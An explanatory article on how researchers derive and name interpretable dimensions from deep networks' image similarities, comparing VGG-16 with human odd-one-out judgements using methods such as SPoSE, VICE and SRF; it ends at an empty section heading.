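# What interpretable dimensions show about how deep networks solve perceptual tasks

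## Representations, strategies and the odd-one-out task

A deep neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers until its answers are right. Some of these networks match or surpass people on benchmarks for recognising what a photograph shows. But nobody writes the procedure that a network learns, and it is hard to work out from the numbers. One approach is to summarise the network's internal response to images using a few dozen dimensions. Each dimension scores every image on a property that people can name, such as "round", "metallic" or "animal". The question is how much we can learn from these dimensions about how the network solves its task, and whether people solve it the same way.

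If the images that score highest on one dimension all show animals, the obvious name for the dimension is "animal-related". This example comes from the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way*, a summary of a study that compared networks with people. The label doesn't establish that the network recognises animals as people do, even though people also sort objects into animals and other things. Martin Hebart, the study's last author, recalled that the network's dimensions at first looked very similar to human ones, though a closer comparison showed the match to be only approximate. Even if the match were perfect, the high-scoring images would not show what in them raises the score, or whether the score affects the network's answers.

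### From an image to a similarity matrix

A network processes an image in layers of simple units. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer into a single new number, its activation. The activations of all the units in a layer, listed in order, form an activation vector, which is the network's representation of the image at that layer. VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, produces a vector of 4,096 numbers in its penultimate layer, the last one before the output. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the Max Planck summary, uses the penultimate layer because it lies closest to the network's behaviour. Researchers infer people's representations from behaviour, chiefly from judgements about which things are alike.

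A single activation seldom corresponds to anything a person could name, so it helps to compare whole vectors. A common measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, if the vectors were (3, 1, 0) for a dog, (2, 2, 0) for a cow and (0, 1, 3) for a car, the dog and the cow would score 3×2 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 8, the dog and the car would score 1, and the cow and the car would score 2. A similarity matrix is a table of these scores for every pair of images. For 1,854 images, it covers about 1.7 million different pairs.

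These tables let researchers compare systems that have nothing physical in common. A unit in VGG-16 has no obvious counterpart in a brain, or even in another network, but a similarity table can be made for any of these systems. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two such tables for the same images. A high correlation means that pairs of images that are alike in one system tend to be alike in the other. The tutorial *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* compares this to city layouts. Madison, Wisconsin, is much smaller than São Paulo, but the two cities could still have similar layouts. One could measure the distances between the station, the town hall and the stadium in each city, and check whether the same pairs lie close together.

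*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists several uses of RSA, including comparing stages of processing within one brain or model, brain data with behaviour, and individuals or species with each other. For example, in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, researchers correlated people's similarity judgements with patterns in brain recordings.

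Representational similarity analysis (RSA) produces a single number, which is a serious limitation for anyone interested in strategy. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a dog's representation can be closer to a cow's than to a car's, without revealing whether the reason is that dogs and cows are alive, or natural, or of a certain size or shape. RSA can test a guess about the reason, but the researcher has to come up with the guess first. For example, the researcher can build a table in which all animals are similar to one another and to nothing else, and correlate it with the network's table.

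With interpretable dimensions, researchers try to get the candidate properties from the data instead. They fit an embedding, a table that gives each image a short list of numbers, so that these lists reproduce the measured similarities or choices. Each column of the table is a dimension.

### What counts as a strategy

The usual vocabulary for describing how a system does something comes from the computational neuroscientist Marr (1982), who argued that an information-processing device needs explaining at several levels. His example was a supermarket cash register. The first level is what the register computes and why. It computes addition, which is the right operation because buying nothing should cost nothing and the order in which the goods reach the till should not change the bill. The second level is how it computes the sum, which requires a way of writing numbers and a procedure, such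 as adding the last digits first and carrying. The third level is the hardware, which can differ even when the procedure is the same. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register's wires and transistors.

Marr's middle level, the "how", consists of a representation and an algorithm that works on it. Every representation makes some information explicit and other information harder to recover. For example, thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of 10 are easy to spot in Arabic numerals, and powers of 2 in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. Marr also pointed out that several algorithms can usually do the same job with the same representation. So a complete description of how a network represents images would narrow down the possible algorithms but wouldn't determine which one the network uses.

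A strategy for a perceptual task is the information in the image that a system uses and the way it combines that information to reach a decision. Strategies in this sense belong at Marr's middle level, although Marr himself used the word one level up, for the general logic of a computation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to AI systems and illustrates them with birds, which all obey the same aerodynamics but differ in how they flap and soar. The paper treats both similarity judgements and systematic errors as evidence about the middle level.

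Errors help distinguish systems with different strategies, because such systems can give the same answers for a long time. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of critical information. He had experience of this from his work with Tomaso Poggio. They had devised an algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, but experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it. Their second algorithm addressed the same problem differently and fitted the human evidence better.

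How finely to describe a strategy is partly a matter of choice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks that learn clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, share one abstract solution even when their circuits look different. Anyone who claims that a network and a person share a strategy therefore has to say at what level of detail. Interpretable dimensions describe strategies by properties of objects and images, such as colour, shape or being an animal, and differences in wiring do not count at that level.

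### Three pictures at a time

How similar a tomato is to a glass of milk depends on what the comparison is for. The odd-one-out task provides this context by adding a third object. A participant looks at three pictures and picks the one least similar to the other two, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) use the tomato in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* to illustrate how the other objects affect the choice. Next to milk and a table, the tomato probably goes with the milk, since both are food. If wine replaces the table, the milk may go with the wine, since both are drinks. With a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could pair with the lipstick for its colour, or with the rock because people can throw both.

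Whether people judge two materials to be similar also depends on the alternative. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, which used a variant of the odd-one-out task, participants judged chrome to be similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, and dissimilar when it was tin.

The similarity of two objects is then the probability that people put them together, across many different third objects. *From photos to sketches*, for example, calculates it as the share of trials containing a given pair in which participants picked the third object as the odd one out. Participants received no instructions about strategy, so they could go by colour, function or anything else that seemed relevant. People often choose by shared category, but some triplets do not allow this. *VICE* (2022), a paper on fitting embeddings to such choices, includes a triplet of a suit, a flamingo and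 a car. No two of these obviously belong together, so people have to choose on some other basis.

Researchers can give a network the same task by feeding it the three images and computing the dot product between each pair of activation vectors. The pair with the highest dot product belongs together, and the remaining image is the odd one out. In the made-up example above, that is the car. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* uses this procedure to measure the percentage of cases in which a network's choice matches the human one. Like an RSA score, this percentage measures how much the network and humans agree, but not why.

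Treating the network as another participant raises two problems. First, VGG-16 was trained to name classes and has no output for "odd one out", so the researchers compute its choice from the penultimate layer, leaving out the final step that turns activations into a class label. A dimension that predicts these choices well therefore describes the representation, but it may or may not matter for the class labels. Second, the network's similarity score for each pair of images is fixed. The third image can change which pair is most similar, but not how similar a tomato and a lipstick are, whereas a person who sees the lipstick may start paying attention to colour.

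A single choice is also little evidence of why a person or network made it. Participants in one trial might see a guitar, an elephant and a chair. The elephant is an easy pick, but it is the only animal, the only thing nobody manufactured, and quite possibly the only grey object. An observer who goes by "animal" and another who goes by "grey" would both choose it. If the experimenter painted the chair grey and replaced the elephant with a horse as brown as the guitar, the first observer would pick the horse and the second the chair. Designing images on which two candidate strategies predict different answers is a basic way to tell them apart, and researchers have used it to separate reliance on shape from reliance on texture.

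### The THINGS objects

Much of this research uses pictures from a collection called THINGS. Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) built it to sample objects systematically, since earlier sets often depended on what an experimenter happened to think of. They started from a list of about 40,000 English words and expressions rated for concreteness, and kept the nouns that scored at least 4 out of 5. They removed people in particular roles ("doctor"), places ("garden"), celestial bodies, and things identifiable only by reading them. They also merged synonyms and split words with two meanings, such as "bat", which got separate entries for the animal and the sports equipment.

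The researchers showed online workers a photograph of each of the remaining 3,228 concepts and dropped 1,374 because the workers named them inconsistently, used a more general word such as "bird" for a blue jay, or named the whole object when the concept was a part. The final collection has 1,854 object concepts and 26,107 photographs, with at least 12 per concept. The 1,854 objects can form over a billion triplets, so experiments can test only a sample.

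The selection limits which dimensions can emerge, because an embedding can only pick up distinctions that its images contain. The concepts include no doctors or pilots, so a dimension for professions is unlikely to emerge, and its absence would not be evidence about the network. The naming test also favours objects that people readily recognise and label, which may make nameable dimensions easier to find than in a random set of photographs.

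### Five claims about a dimension

"The network has an animal dimension" can mean several things, and they need different evidence. In order, the claims are:

1. The dimension helps reproduce similarities. An embedding that includes it has to predict similarities or odd-one-out choices that played no part in the fitting, and predict them worse without it.
2. People can name the dimension. Different people who look at its highest-scoring images have to agree on a name, which is what "interpretable" means.
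3. The dimension tracks the named property. Its scores have to follow that property across the whole range of images, including images that an experimenter has altered to add or remove it.
4. The dimension affects the network's decisions. Changing the corresponding information inside the network has to change its answers in the way the name predicts.
5. The dimension plays the same part in human decisions. People and the network have to respond alike when the property conflicts with others, and to go wrong on the same images more often than their accuracies alone would lead one to expect.

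An animal dimension could pass the first two tests but actually respond to fur, or to the grass that animals tend to stand on. It could also track animals accurately without the final layer using it. A dimension can pass a later test without passing the earlier ones, since one that nobody can name may well affect the network's decisions.

The biggest step is from describing a representation to explaining decisions. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), who derive dimensions for 162 networks in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, distinguish discovering concepts in a representation from estimating how much each concept contributes to the output. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, go further and call a pattern of activity a representation only if the information can be read out of it reliably and intervening on it changes behaviour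 as expected. Most work on dimensions uses the word more loosely, for whatever activations an image produces. The 2025 study by Mahner and colleagues speaks of "divergent strategies for representing images", which concerns how a system arranges images internally, and whether the systems also reach their decisions differently is a separate question.

Knowing which claims hold matters most for images unlike those the network has already processed. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *When AI “thinks” like us* notes that machines often generalise less robustly than people do. A named dimension could help predict where they will fail, but only if the name is right and the network's decisions depend on the dimension. If an "animal" dimension actually tracks fur, the network may fail on hairless cats and fur coats. If no decision depends on the dimension, understanding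 it won't help predict failures. A safety engineer needs the comparison with people only to check the assumption that a network that agrees with us on ordinary photographs will also agree with us on other images.

Scientists who use networks as models of human vision need to compare how the networks and people reach their answers. A network that gets the same answers as people by other means does not explain how people recognise things, however accurate it is. For these scientists, a dimension that people can name is a hypothesis about human vision that they still have to test on people.

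## Deriving a small set of dimensions from a network

In their 2025 study, Mahner and colleagues reduced the 4,096 numbers in VGG-16's penultimate layer to 70 dimensions. They treated the network as a participant in the odd-one-out task, because psychologists already had a method for turning people's choices into dimensions, and using the same method for both would make the results comparable. The procedure has six steps:

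1. Choose a layer and record its activations for every image.
2. Compute the dot product between the activation vectors of each pair of images.
3. Draw triplets of images at random, and take the pair with the highest dot product as the network's choice.
4. Fit an embedding that predicts these choices, with no negative numbers in it and with most numbers close to zero.
5. Prune the dimensions on which too few images have a reliable score.
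6. Repeat the fitting from other random starting points, and check that the same dimensions come back.

### Simulating the network's choices

Mahner and colleagues used 24,102 photographs, 13 for each of the 1,854 THINGS objects. These form about 2.3 trillion triplets, so the researchers drew 20 million at random. The sample contains 60 million pairings, but the photographs form 290 million different pairs, so most pairs never appeared. An embedding can still predict how similar the photographs in those pairs are, because each photograph appeared in about 2,500 triplets and its short row of numbers has to fit them all.

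The simulated choices discard some of the information in the dot products. If the three pairs in a triplet score 8, 2 and 1, the choice is the same as if they scored 8, 7.9 and 7.9. Combining many triplets recovers some of this information, since a pair with a very high score is chosen alongside almost any third image, while a pair with a middling score often isn't. The simulated choice is always the same for the same three photographs, whereas people's choices vary, which limits how well any embedding can predict them.

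A model that follows instructions can do the task itself. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 language models which of two items was more similar to a third, and collected 35,000 answers from each model. They used these answers instead of computing choices from a layer because there is no general way to tell which part of a language model carries its knowledge of concepts, and because giving people and models the same test makes the comparison fairer. The answers are also real outputs of the model, but they don't describe any particular layer.

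### SPoSE: from choices to dimensions

Zheng and colleagues developed the original method for human choices, Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), in 2019. It gives each object a row of numbers, none of them negative, and uses the dot product of two rows as the similarity of the two objects. For example, an embedding with three dimensions might contain these rows:

| | animal | metal | round |
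|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| beetle | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| spoon | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The dog and the beetle have a similarity of 2×1 + 0×0.5 + 0.2×0.5 = 2.1. The dog and the spoon have a similarity of 0.1, and the beetle and the spoon 1.25, mostly because both are somewhat metallic. To turn these similarities into probabilities, SPoSE uses a formula called the softmax. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each similarity, and divides each result by the total:

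P(dog and beetle) = e^2.1 / (e^2.1 + e^0.1 + e^1.25) = 8.17 / 12.76 ≈ 0.64

The model therefore predicts that people will pick the spoon as the odd one out 64% of the time, the dog 27% and the beetle 9%. To find out how much a dimension matters to this prediction, a researcher can delete its column and repeat the calculation.

The probabilities account for both people changing their minds and people disagreeing with each other, which Zheng and colleagues did not try to separate. The size of the scores reflects how predictable the choice is. Doubling every number in the table would keep the three similarities in the same order but raise the probability of the dog-beetle pair from 0.64 to 0.97.

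To fit the embedding, a computer starts from random numbers and adjusts them to make the observed choices as probable as possible. It also applies a penalty proportional to the sum of all the numbers in the table, so a score stays above zero only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. This makes the embedding sparse, so each object scores close to zero on most dimensions. Zheng and colleagues expected sparse, non-negative dimensions to be easier to interpret. A spoon doesn't need a score for how much of a vegetable it is, and a high score on one dimension can't cancel a high score on another. As a side effect, lacking the same property can't make two objects more similar, since 0×0 adds nothing. If a network groups all non-animals together, the embedding needs a separate dimension for them, such as "man-made".

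The penalty also merges similar dimensions. Suppose two identical columns each give two objects a score of 1. Together, the columns add 1×1 + 1×1 = 2 to the objects' similarity. A single column with scores of 1.41 adds the same amount, because 1.41×1.41 ≈ 2, but its penalty for each object is 1.41 instead of 2. Zheng and colleagues point out that a penalty on the squares of the scores would not have this effect, since it would be 2 either way. Merging makes the embedding smaller and easier to reproduce, but it can also combine distinct properties, such as "wooden" and "brown".

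Zheng and colleagues fitted SPoSE to 1.45 million human choices. They started with 90 dimensions, many of which shrank almost to nothing, and kept 49. The embedding predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets. Guessing would give 33.3%, and a perfect model could reach only about 67.3%, because that is how often people choose the most popular answer.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the embedding could predict similarities between pairs of objects it had not been fitted on. They picked 48 objects from different categories and refitted the embedding without any triplet that contained two or more of them. Its predicted similarities for the 48 objects correlated at 0.90 with those they measured in a separate experiment, explaining about 81% of the variance.

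The individual dimensions were less stable than the predictions. When the researchers repeated the fitting 11 times from other random starting points, they got between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, about 39 of them had a counterpart in another run with a correlation of at least 0.8. The remaining ten or so depended more on the starting point, so it would be risky to build a theory on any of them.

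### VICE: adding uncertainty

SPoSE has no principled rule for which dimensions to keep or when to stop fitting. Its penalty also rises in proportion to the score, which implies that scores should become steadily rarer as they get larger, but many of the actual scores were close to zero and the rest were spread over a wide range. Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings (VICE) was designed to fix these problems.

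VICE keeps SPoSE's choice rule but estimates each number in the table as a bell curve, whose mean serves as the score and whose standard deviation shows how uncertain that score is. The method is Bayesian, so it starts from an assumption about which scores are plausible, called a prior, and updates it using the choices. VICE uses a "spike-and-slab" prior, which mixes two bell curves centred on zero, a narrow spike for objects to which a property does not apply and a wide slab for those to which it applies to some degree. By default, the two curves have equal weight, and the standard deviation is 0.25 for the spike and 1 for the slab. Researchers can therefore control how many objects have a property separately from how large the scores can get.

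VICE also uses the uncertainty to prune dimensions. For each dimension, it counts the objects whose scores are above zero with at least 95% probability, after correcting for testing many objects at once. It drops any dimension with five or fewer such objects. For example, a score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have a 99% probability of being above zero, while the same score with a standard deviation of 0.4 would have only an 89% probability and would not count. Fitting stops when the number of remaining dimensions has stayed the same for a set number of passes through the data, such as 500.

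On the 1.45 million human choices, the two methods predicted new choices about equally well, at 63.8% for VICE and 63.7% for SPoSE. But VICE needed an average of 44 dimensions instead of 52, and 87% of its dimensions recurred across 20 random starts, compared with 81% for SPoSE. With only 5% of the choices, SPoSE did little better than guessing, while VICE still did much better.

They also tested both methods on choices among 36 foods. VICE described the foods with 5 dimensions and SPoSE with 16, but their accuracy was almost the same (69.3% and 69.8%). Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that an embedding has the right number of dimensions.

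Mahner and colleagues used VICE for both sides of their 2025 comparison. For VGG-16, they started with 150 dimensions and repeated the fitting from 32 random starting points. To check whether a dimension recurred, they split the images in half. They used one half to find the dimension's closest match in another run and the other half to measure how well the two correlated, so that chance similarities used to select the match would not inflate the correlation. They kept the run whose dimensions recurred most reliably.

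This run's 70 dimensions reproduced 84.03% of the variance in the network's similarities. The human embedding, derived from 4.7 million choices, had 68 dimensions and reproduced 82.85% of the variance in the measured similarities of the 48 objects. Some of the remaining variance is noise in the human choices, and without it the figure rises to 91.20%. The network's choices contain no such noise to explain the missing 16%, so its 70 dimensions probably leave out some of what the network represents.

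### Factorizing the similarity matrix

For a network, the detour through simulated choices isn't strictly necessary, since researchers already have all the similarities. In 2026, Mahner and colleagues introduced similarity-based representation factorization (SRF), which works on the similarity matrix directly. If S is the similarity matrix and W is the embedding, with one row per image, the method looks for a W with no negative numbers such that

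S ≈ WWᵀ

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so each entry of WWᵀ is the dot product of two images' rows in W. The method adjusts W to minimise the sum of the squared differences between S and WWᵀ. It can skip missing entries in S, so it works even when some pairs have no measured similarity. It uses no softmax and no explicit penalty on the scores.

The number of columns in W, known as the rank, is chosen separately. SRF hides some of the similarities, fits embeddings of different ranks to the others, and chooses the rank that best predicts the hidden ones. But the similarities in a table aren't independent, so some can determine others. Suppose there is only one dimension, and image A has a similarity of 4 with itself, 2 with image B and 6 with image C. Then A's score has to be 2, B's 1 and C's 3, so the similarity of B and C has to be 3. An embedding with too many dimensions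 can also predict that entry, so hiding it may not reveal that the rank is too high. Mahner and colleagues therefore leave out enough of the table beforehand that the remaining entries no longer determine the hidden ones.

If the chosen rank is too high, the extra columns may fit noise in the data and still look coherent to someone examining their top images. People can find a pattern in many collections of photographs, so a plausible name doesn't prove that a dimension is real.

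Mahner and colleagues tested SRF on simulated data, where they knew the true dimensions. They varied how much the dimensions overlapped, from each item belonging mainly to one dimension to every item having similar scores on many. SRF recovered the true dimensions accurately when the overlap was low or moderate, but less accurately as it increased further. Moderate noise reduced accuracy much less. SRF also worked well when some similarities were missing, and did better when the researchers left the gaps empty than when they filled them with estimates. It identified the true number of dimensions more accurately than two standard methods, the scree test and parallel analysis.

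Another simulation compared how well SRF and RSA detect a known property. RSA tests the property against the whole similarity matrix, so all the other properties act as noise. SRF first splits the matrix into dimensions, then tests the property against the dimension that matches it best. SRF detected the true properties at noise levels where RSA often missed them, and its advantage was largest for properties that contributed little to the overall similarities.

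These results are encouraging, but the simulations were favourable to SRF. Mahner and colleagues generated the similarities by multiplying a non-negative table by its own transpose, usually with added noise, which is the structure SRF assumes. For the comparison with RSA, they gave SRF the correct number of dimensions. A real network may combine properties in other ways, and nobody knows in advance how much its dimensions overlap.

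SRF also gives a different answer for people. From the same 4.7 million choices, it derived 35 dimensions, about half as many as SPoSE or VICE:

| Data | Method | Dimensions | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 million human choices | SPoSE | 49 | 63.7% of new choices; about 81% of the variance for 48 objects |
| 4.7 million human choices | SPoSE | 66 | 64.1% of new choices |
| 4.7 million human choices | VICE | 68 | 82.85% of the variance for 48 objects (91.20% without noise) |
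| 4.7 million human choices | SRF | 35 | 64.0% of new choices; about 81% of the variance for 48 objects |
| 20 million VGG-16 choices | VICE | 70 | 84.03% of the variance for the network's images |

SPoSE's 66 dimensions predicted only 0.15 percentage points more of the choices than SRF's 35. The additional dimensions may still capture real properties, such as ones that matter for only a few objects and therefore seldom affect a random triplet. But the number of dimensions depends on the amount of data and on the method's rules for merging and pruning, so these counts don't show that people use 66 properties or that VGG-16 uses 70.

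### Why the axes are partly the analyst's choice

Even if everyone agreed on the number of dimensions, they could disagree about what the dimensions are. Each row of an embedding can be drawn as a point, with the dimensions as axes. Dot products depend only on how far the points are from the origin and on the angles between them. If a researcher rotates all the points together around the origin, every score can change, but the similarities stay the same. In symbols, for a rotation Q,

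(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

because Qᵀ undoes Q. In an appendix to the SRF paper, Mahner and colleagues also prove that, given enough similarities, rotations are in almost all cases the only small changes to W that preserve them.

Studdiford and colleagues used this freedom to rotate each language model's embedding until it fit the human one as closely as possible, then compared them. This works for measuring overall agreement, but it gives the original axes no special meaning. Anyone who wants to name the axes needs a reason to prefer one rotation over the others.

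Requiring non-negative scores rules out many rotations, since they would make some scores negative, but it doesn't always rule out all of them. Suppose two images have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), where the first number stands for "animal" and the second for "round". Each image has a similarity of 5 with itself, and the two have a similarity of 4 with each other. The rotated rows (2.236, 0) and (1.789, 1.342) give the same similarities and also contain no negative numbers. Both images have both properties in the original table, but in the rotated one the first image has only one property, and the second has that property plus another. Since both tables give the same similarities, we can't use the similarities to determine which description is right.

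SPoSE would still favour the rotated table, which has a lower penalty because its scores add up to about 5.37, compared with 6 for the original. The penalty reflects the researchers' preference for sparse descriptions, which may be sensible but isn't evidence about how the network or the person represents the images.

Non-negativity does fix the axes if every dimension has at least one "pure" image, one that scores above zero on that dimension and zero on all the others. For example, suppose the set also contains an image with the row (1, 0). The rotation above would turn this row into (0.894, −0.447), and SRF doesn't allow the negative value. An image with the row (0, 1) rules out rotations in the opposite direction.

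The same argument works for any number of dimensions. Rotating a pure image gives a multiple of one row of Q, so if every dimension has a pure image, Q has no negative entries. The rows of Q are also at right angles to each other, which is possible for non-negative rows only if no two of them have a positive entry in the same column. Q can therefore only reorder the dimensions. So if the embedding fits exactly and the number of dimensions is fixed, the factorization is unique except for the order of its columns.

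With two dimensions, pure images are also necessary. With three or more, the axes can sometimes be fixed without them, but for any two dimensions, some image must still score on the first but not the second, and another on the second but not the first. If every image that scored on "animal" also scored on "furry", the two axes could be rotated slightly without making any score negative. Meeting this requirement isn't always enough to fix the axes. The rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) meet it, but they give the same similarities as (1/3, 1/3, 4/3), (1/3, 4/3, 1/3) and (4/3, 1/3, 1/3).

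In their study of 162 networks, Mahner and colleagues assume that the dimensions are unique apart from their order. This is mathematically guaranteed only under certain conditions, and real embeddings may not meet the simplest of them, which requires objects that score on only one dimension. In the 49-dimension human embedding of Zheng and colleagues, the median object had scores on 14 dimensions, and no object had scores on fewer than three.

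Repeating the fitting gives the best evidence that the axes are stable. SRF has no penalty that favors one rotation over another, so if many rotations fitted equally well, different random starting points should lead to different dimensions. Mahner and colleagues ran it from 30 starting points on each of eight datasets. The average reliability of the dimensions was at least 0.82, where 1 is perfect, and it was 0.94 for CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. This suggests that non-negativity determines the axes fairly well in practice, although small rotations could still go unnoticed.

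Repeated fitting is less informative for SPoSE and VICE. Their sparsity rules favour the same kind of solution, so a dimension can recur in every run because of the rule. To test for this, researchers would have to change the rule as well as the starting point.

### Sparse autoencoders

All of these methods describe a network through the similarities between images. Sparse autoencoders, which have become a common tool for interpreting networks, work on the activations themselves. An autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to copy its input. For each activation vector, a sparse autoencoder computes a long list of numbers, most of which are zero. It then approximates the vector by adding up directions, which are fixed patterns across the layer's units, each multiplied by its number in the list. If training goes well, each direction corresponds to a concept, and the list shows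 which concepts are present in an image.

The list can have thousands of entries, more than the layer has units. This matters because a network may store concepts "in superposition", representing more concepts than it has units by letting their patterns overlap. Mahner and colleagues, who studied 162 networks, acknowledge that non-negative factorization can't recover concepts stored this way. It also works poorly for concepts at several levels of abstraction, such as "animal" and "dog". A sparse autoencoder may be able to find a rare feature that hardly affects the similarities between images.

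Sparse autoencoders also make it easier to intervene on a network, because researchers can add a direction to the activations, or remove it, and see how the output changes. A dimension from SPoSE, VICE or SRF is just a column of scores for a particular set of images. To score a new image, Mahner and colleagues had to fit another model that predicts the scores from VGG-16's activations.

These directions, like single units, are hard to compare across systems. To compare two networks, researchers have to align the networks' activations and then match thousands of features. Sparse autoencoders also still depend on the analyst, who chooses the number of directions and how strongly to enforce sparsity.

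### Layer, similarity measure and image set

The choice of layer determines which stage of the network's processing the dimensions describe. Mahner and colleagues derived embeddings from VGG-16's penultimate layer and from an early, a middle and a late convolutional layer. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and the researchers averaged each filter's activations over all positions, so the embeddings from these layers couldn't reflect where something appeared. The early layers had the largest share of dimensions related to appearance, while the penultimate layer had the largest share related to meaning and was the most similar to people.

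The similarity measure matters because the dot product depends on how strong the activations are as well as on their pattern. In the earlier example, the dog had the activations (3, 1, 0), the cow (2, 2, 0) and the car (0, 1, 3), and the car was the odd one out. If the car's activations were five times as strong, its dot product with the cow would rise from 2 to 10, above the 8 for the dog and the cow, and the dog would become the odd one out. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, so it would still pair the dog with the cow.

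For most of the networks and brain recordings in their 2026 work, Mahner and colleagues instead used a distance-based measure, the radial basis function. Identical activation vectors have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate the analyst chooses. With the setting in the SRF paper, two images have a similarity of 0.46 at half the typical distance and only 0.04 at the typical distance. The dimensions therefore depend mostly on which images are close neighbours and very little on how far apart the other images are.

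The softmax formula shows why the image set limits which dimensions can emerge. If all the images showed animals and had the same score on "animal", this dimension would add the same amount to all three similarities in every triplet. The softmax probabilities would not change, so the dimension could not be recovered from the choices, however important it was to the network. Finer distinctions emerge instead. When Mahner and colleagues applied SRF to people's similarity ratings of 120 animal photographs, they found 10 dimensions, which separated groups such as birds and insects. A set of 92 images of faces, bodies and objects gave only two dimensions, and the main distinction was between animate and inanimate things.

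The number of photographs per object matters too. VGG-16's embedding used 13 photographs of each object, so it can show that two pictures of the same dog differ in colour, viewpoint or background. The human embedding used only one, so we can't tell the effect of the object from that of its background using people's choices alone.

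## Naming the dimensions and testing the names

Each of VGG-16's 70 dimensions starts out as an unnamed column of 24,102 scores. To find out what a dimension stands for, researchers show people some of the high-scoring photographs and ask what the images have in common. The answer is a hypothesis that the researchers then have to test.

### How people name a dimension

Mahner and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people to label VGG-16's dimensions. For each dimension, participants looked at 30 photographs in five rows. The top row showed the photographs with the highest scores, and the other rows showed photographs at the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd percentiles from the top. Participants could write up to five labels, and the researchers displayed the six most frequent ones.

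The lower rows help narrow down the name. If the top row shows six strawberries, the dimension could stand for strawberries, fruit or red things. If there are fire engines two rows down, "red" becomes the best guess. But the labellers didn't see the bottom two-thirds of the ranking, so they couldn't tell whether many red things had low scores.

Two members of the laboratory then rated whether each dimension reflected one concept, several concepts or nothing interpretable. They didn't know which dimensions came from a network and which from people. They agreed on 90.00% of these ratings, and on 81.86% of the ratings of whether a dimension was visual or semantic. A third rater settled the disagreements. These percentages include agreement by chance, which can be high when one answer is common. For example, two raters who each answered "one concept" at random 90% of the time would agree on at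 least 81% of the dimensions on average.

Raters could interpret most of VGG-16's embedding. The dimensions they couldn't interpret made up 8.02% of it, measured by the size of the dimensions' scores, compared with 3.83% of the human embedding.

The uninterpretable part may be much larger in other networks. In a 2026 study of 162 networks, Mahner and colleagues showed online raters the 64 highest-scoring images for each of 1,059 dimensions. The raters found no shared concept or appearance in 78% of the dimensions that seldom recurred in other networks, but in only 4% of those that recurred most widely. The dimensions that seldom recurred were just as important for reproducing a network's similarities, so a researcher who ignores dimensions that can't be named may miss a large part of the representation.

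The two studies aren't directly comparable. The 2026 study gave every network 50 dimensions, used a different similarity measure and relied on online raters. The typical rater agreed with the majority only 67% of the time.

### Scoring new images

To test the names, Mahner and colleagues needed to score images outside the embedding. They used linear regression, which predicts each score as a weighted sum of the 4,096 activations in the penultimate layer. The predictions explained more than 75% of the variance in every dimension, and more than 85% in most.

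This result doesn't show whether the names are right. The regression doesn't use them, and it might work just as well for a dimension that nobody could name. But a poor fit would have undermined the other tests, which all measure the predicted score instead of the original one. Even when the regression explains 75% of the variance, its typical error is half the standard deviation of the scores, so a small change in a predicted score may not mean much.

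### Heatmaps

The first test of the names used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. It calculates how much the output would change if the activations at each position changed slightly. Researchers usually apply it to a class label such as "dog", but Mahner and colleagues applied it to the dimension scores.

If the heatmaps for an "animal" dimension highlighted the grass around the animals, the name would probably be wrong. In Mahner and colleagues' examples, the highlighted regions fit the names. But a heatmap only shows where the relevant information is, so if it highlights a dog, the dimension could stand for "animal", "furry" or "brown".

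A heatmap can also look sensible without depending on anything the network has learned. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a check by Adebayo and colleagues, who had noticed that a heatmap can look like a good explanation when it only traces the edges in an image. The check replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the deepest. If the heatmap stays much the same, it doesn't reflect what the network learned. The paper applies the check to its own network, whose heatmaps changed a lot. Randomising the final layer reduced their correlation with the originals to less than 0.5.

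### Edited images

A more direct test is to change one property of an image and leave the rest alone. For example, Mahner and colleagues turned a white toilet black, made a set of bottles more curved, and changed the background behind a manhole.

If a dimension stands for "white", its score should fall when a white toilet in the image turns black. If the score stayed the same, or fell just as much when only the background changed, the name would be wrong. The results largely matched the researchers' predictions.

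This test gives the best evidence for a name of any in the study, because it separates properties that usually occur together. But three examples can't show how reliably a dimension follows its name across thousands of objects. An edit can also change more than one property. A white toilet recolored black is darker as well as less white, so a "bright" dimension would fall too. Painting the toilet pale yellow would help tell whiteness from brightness, since the toilet would stay bright though no longer white.

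### Images that maximise a dimension

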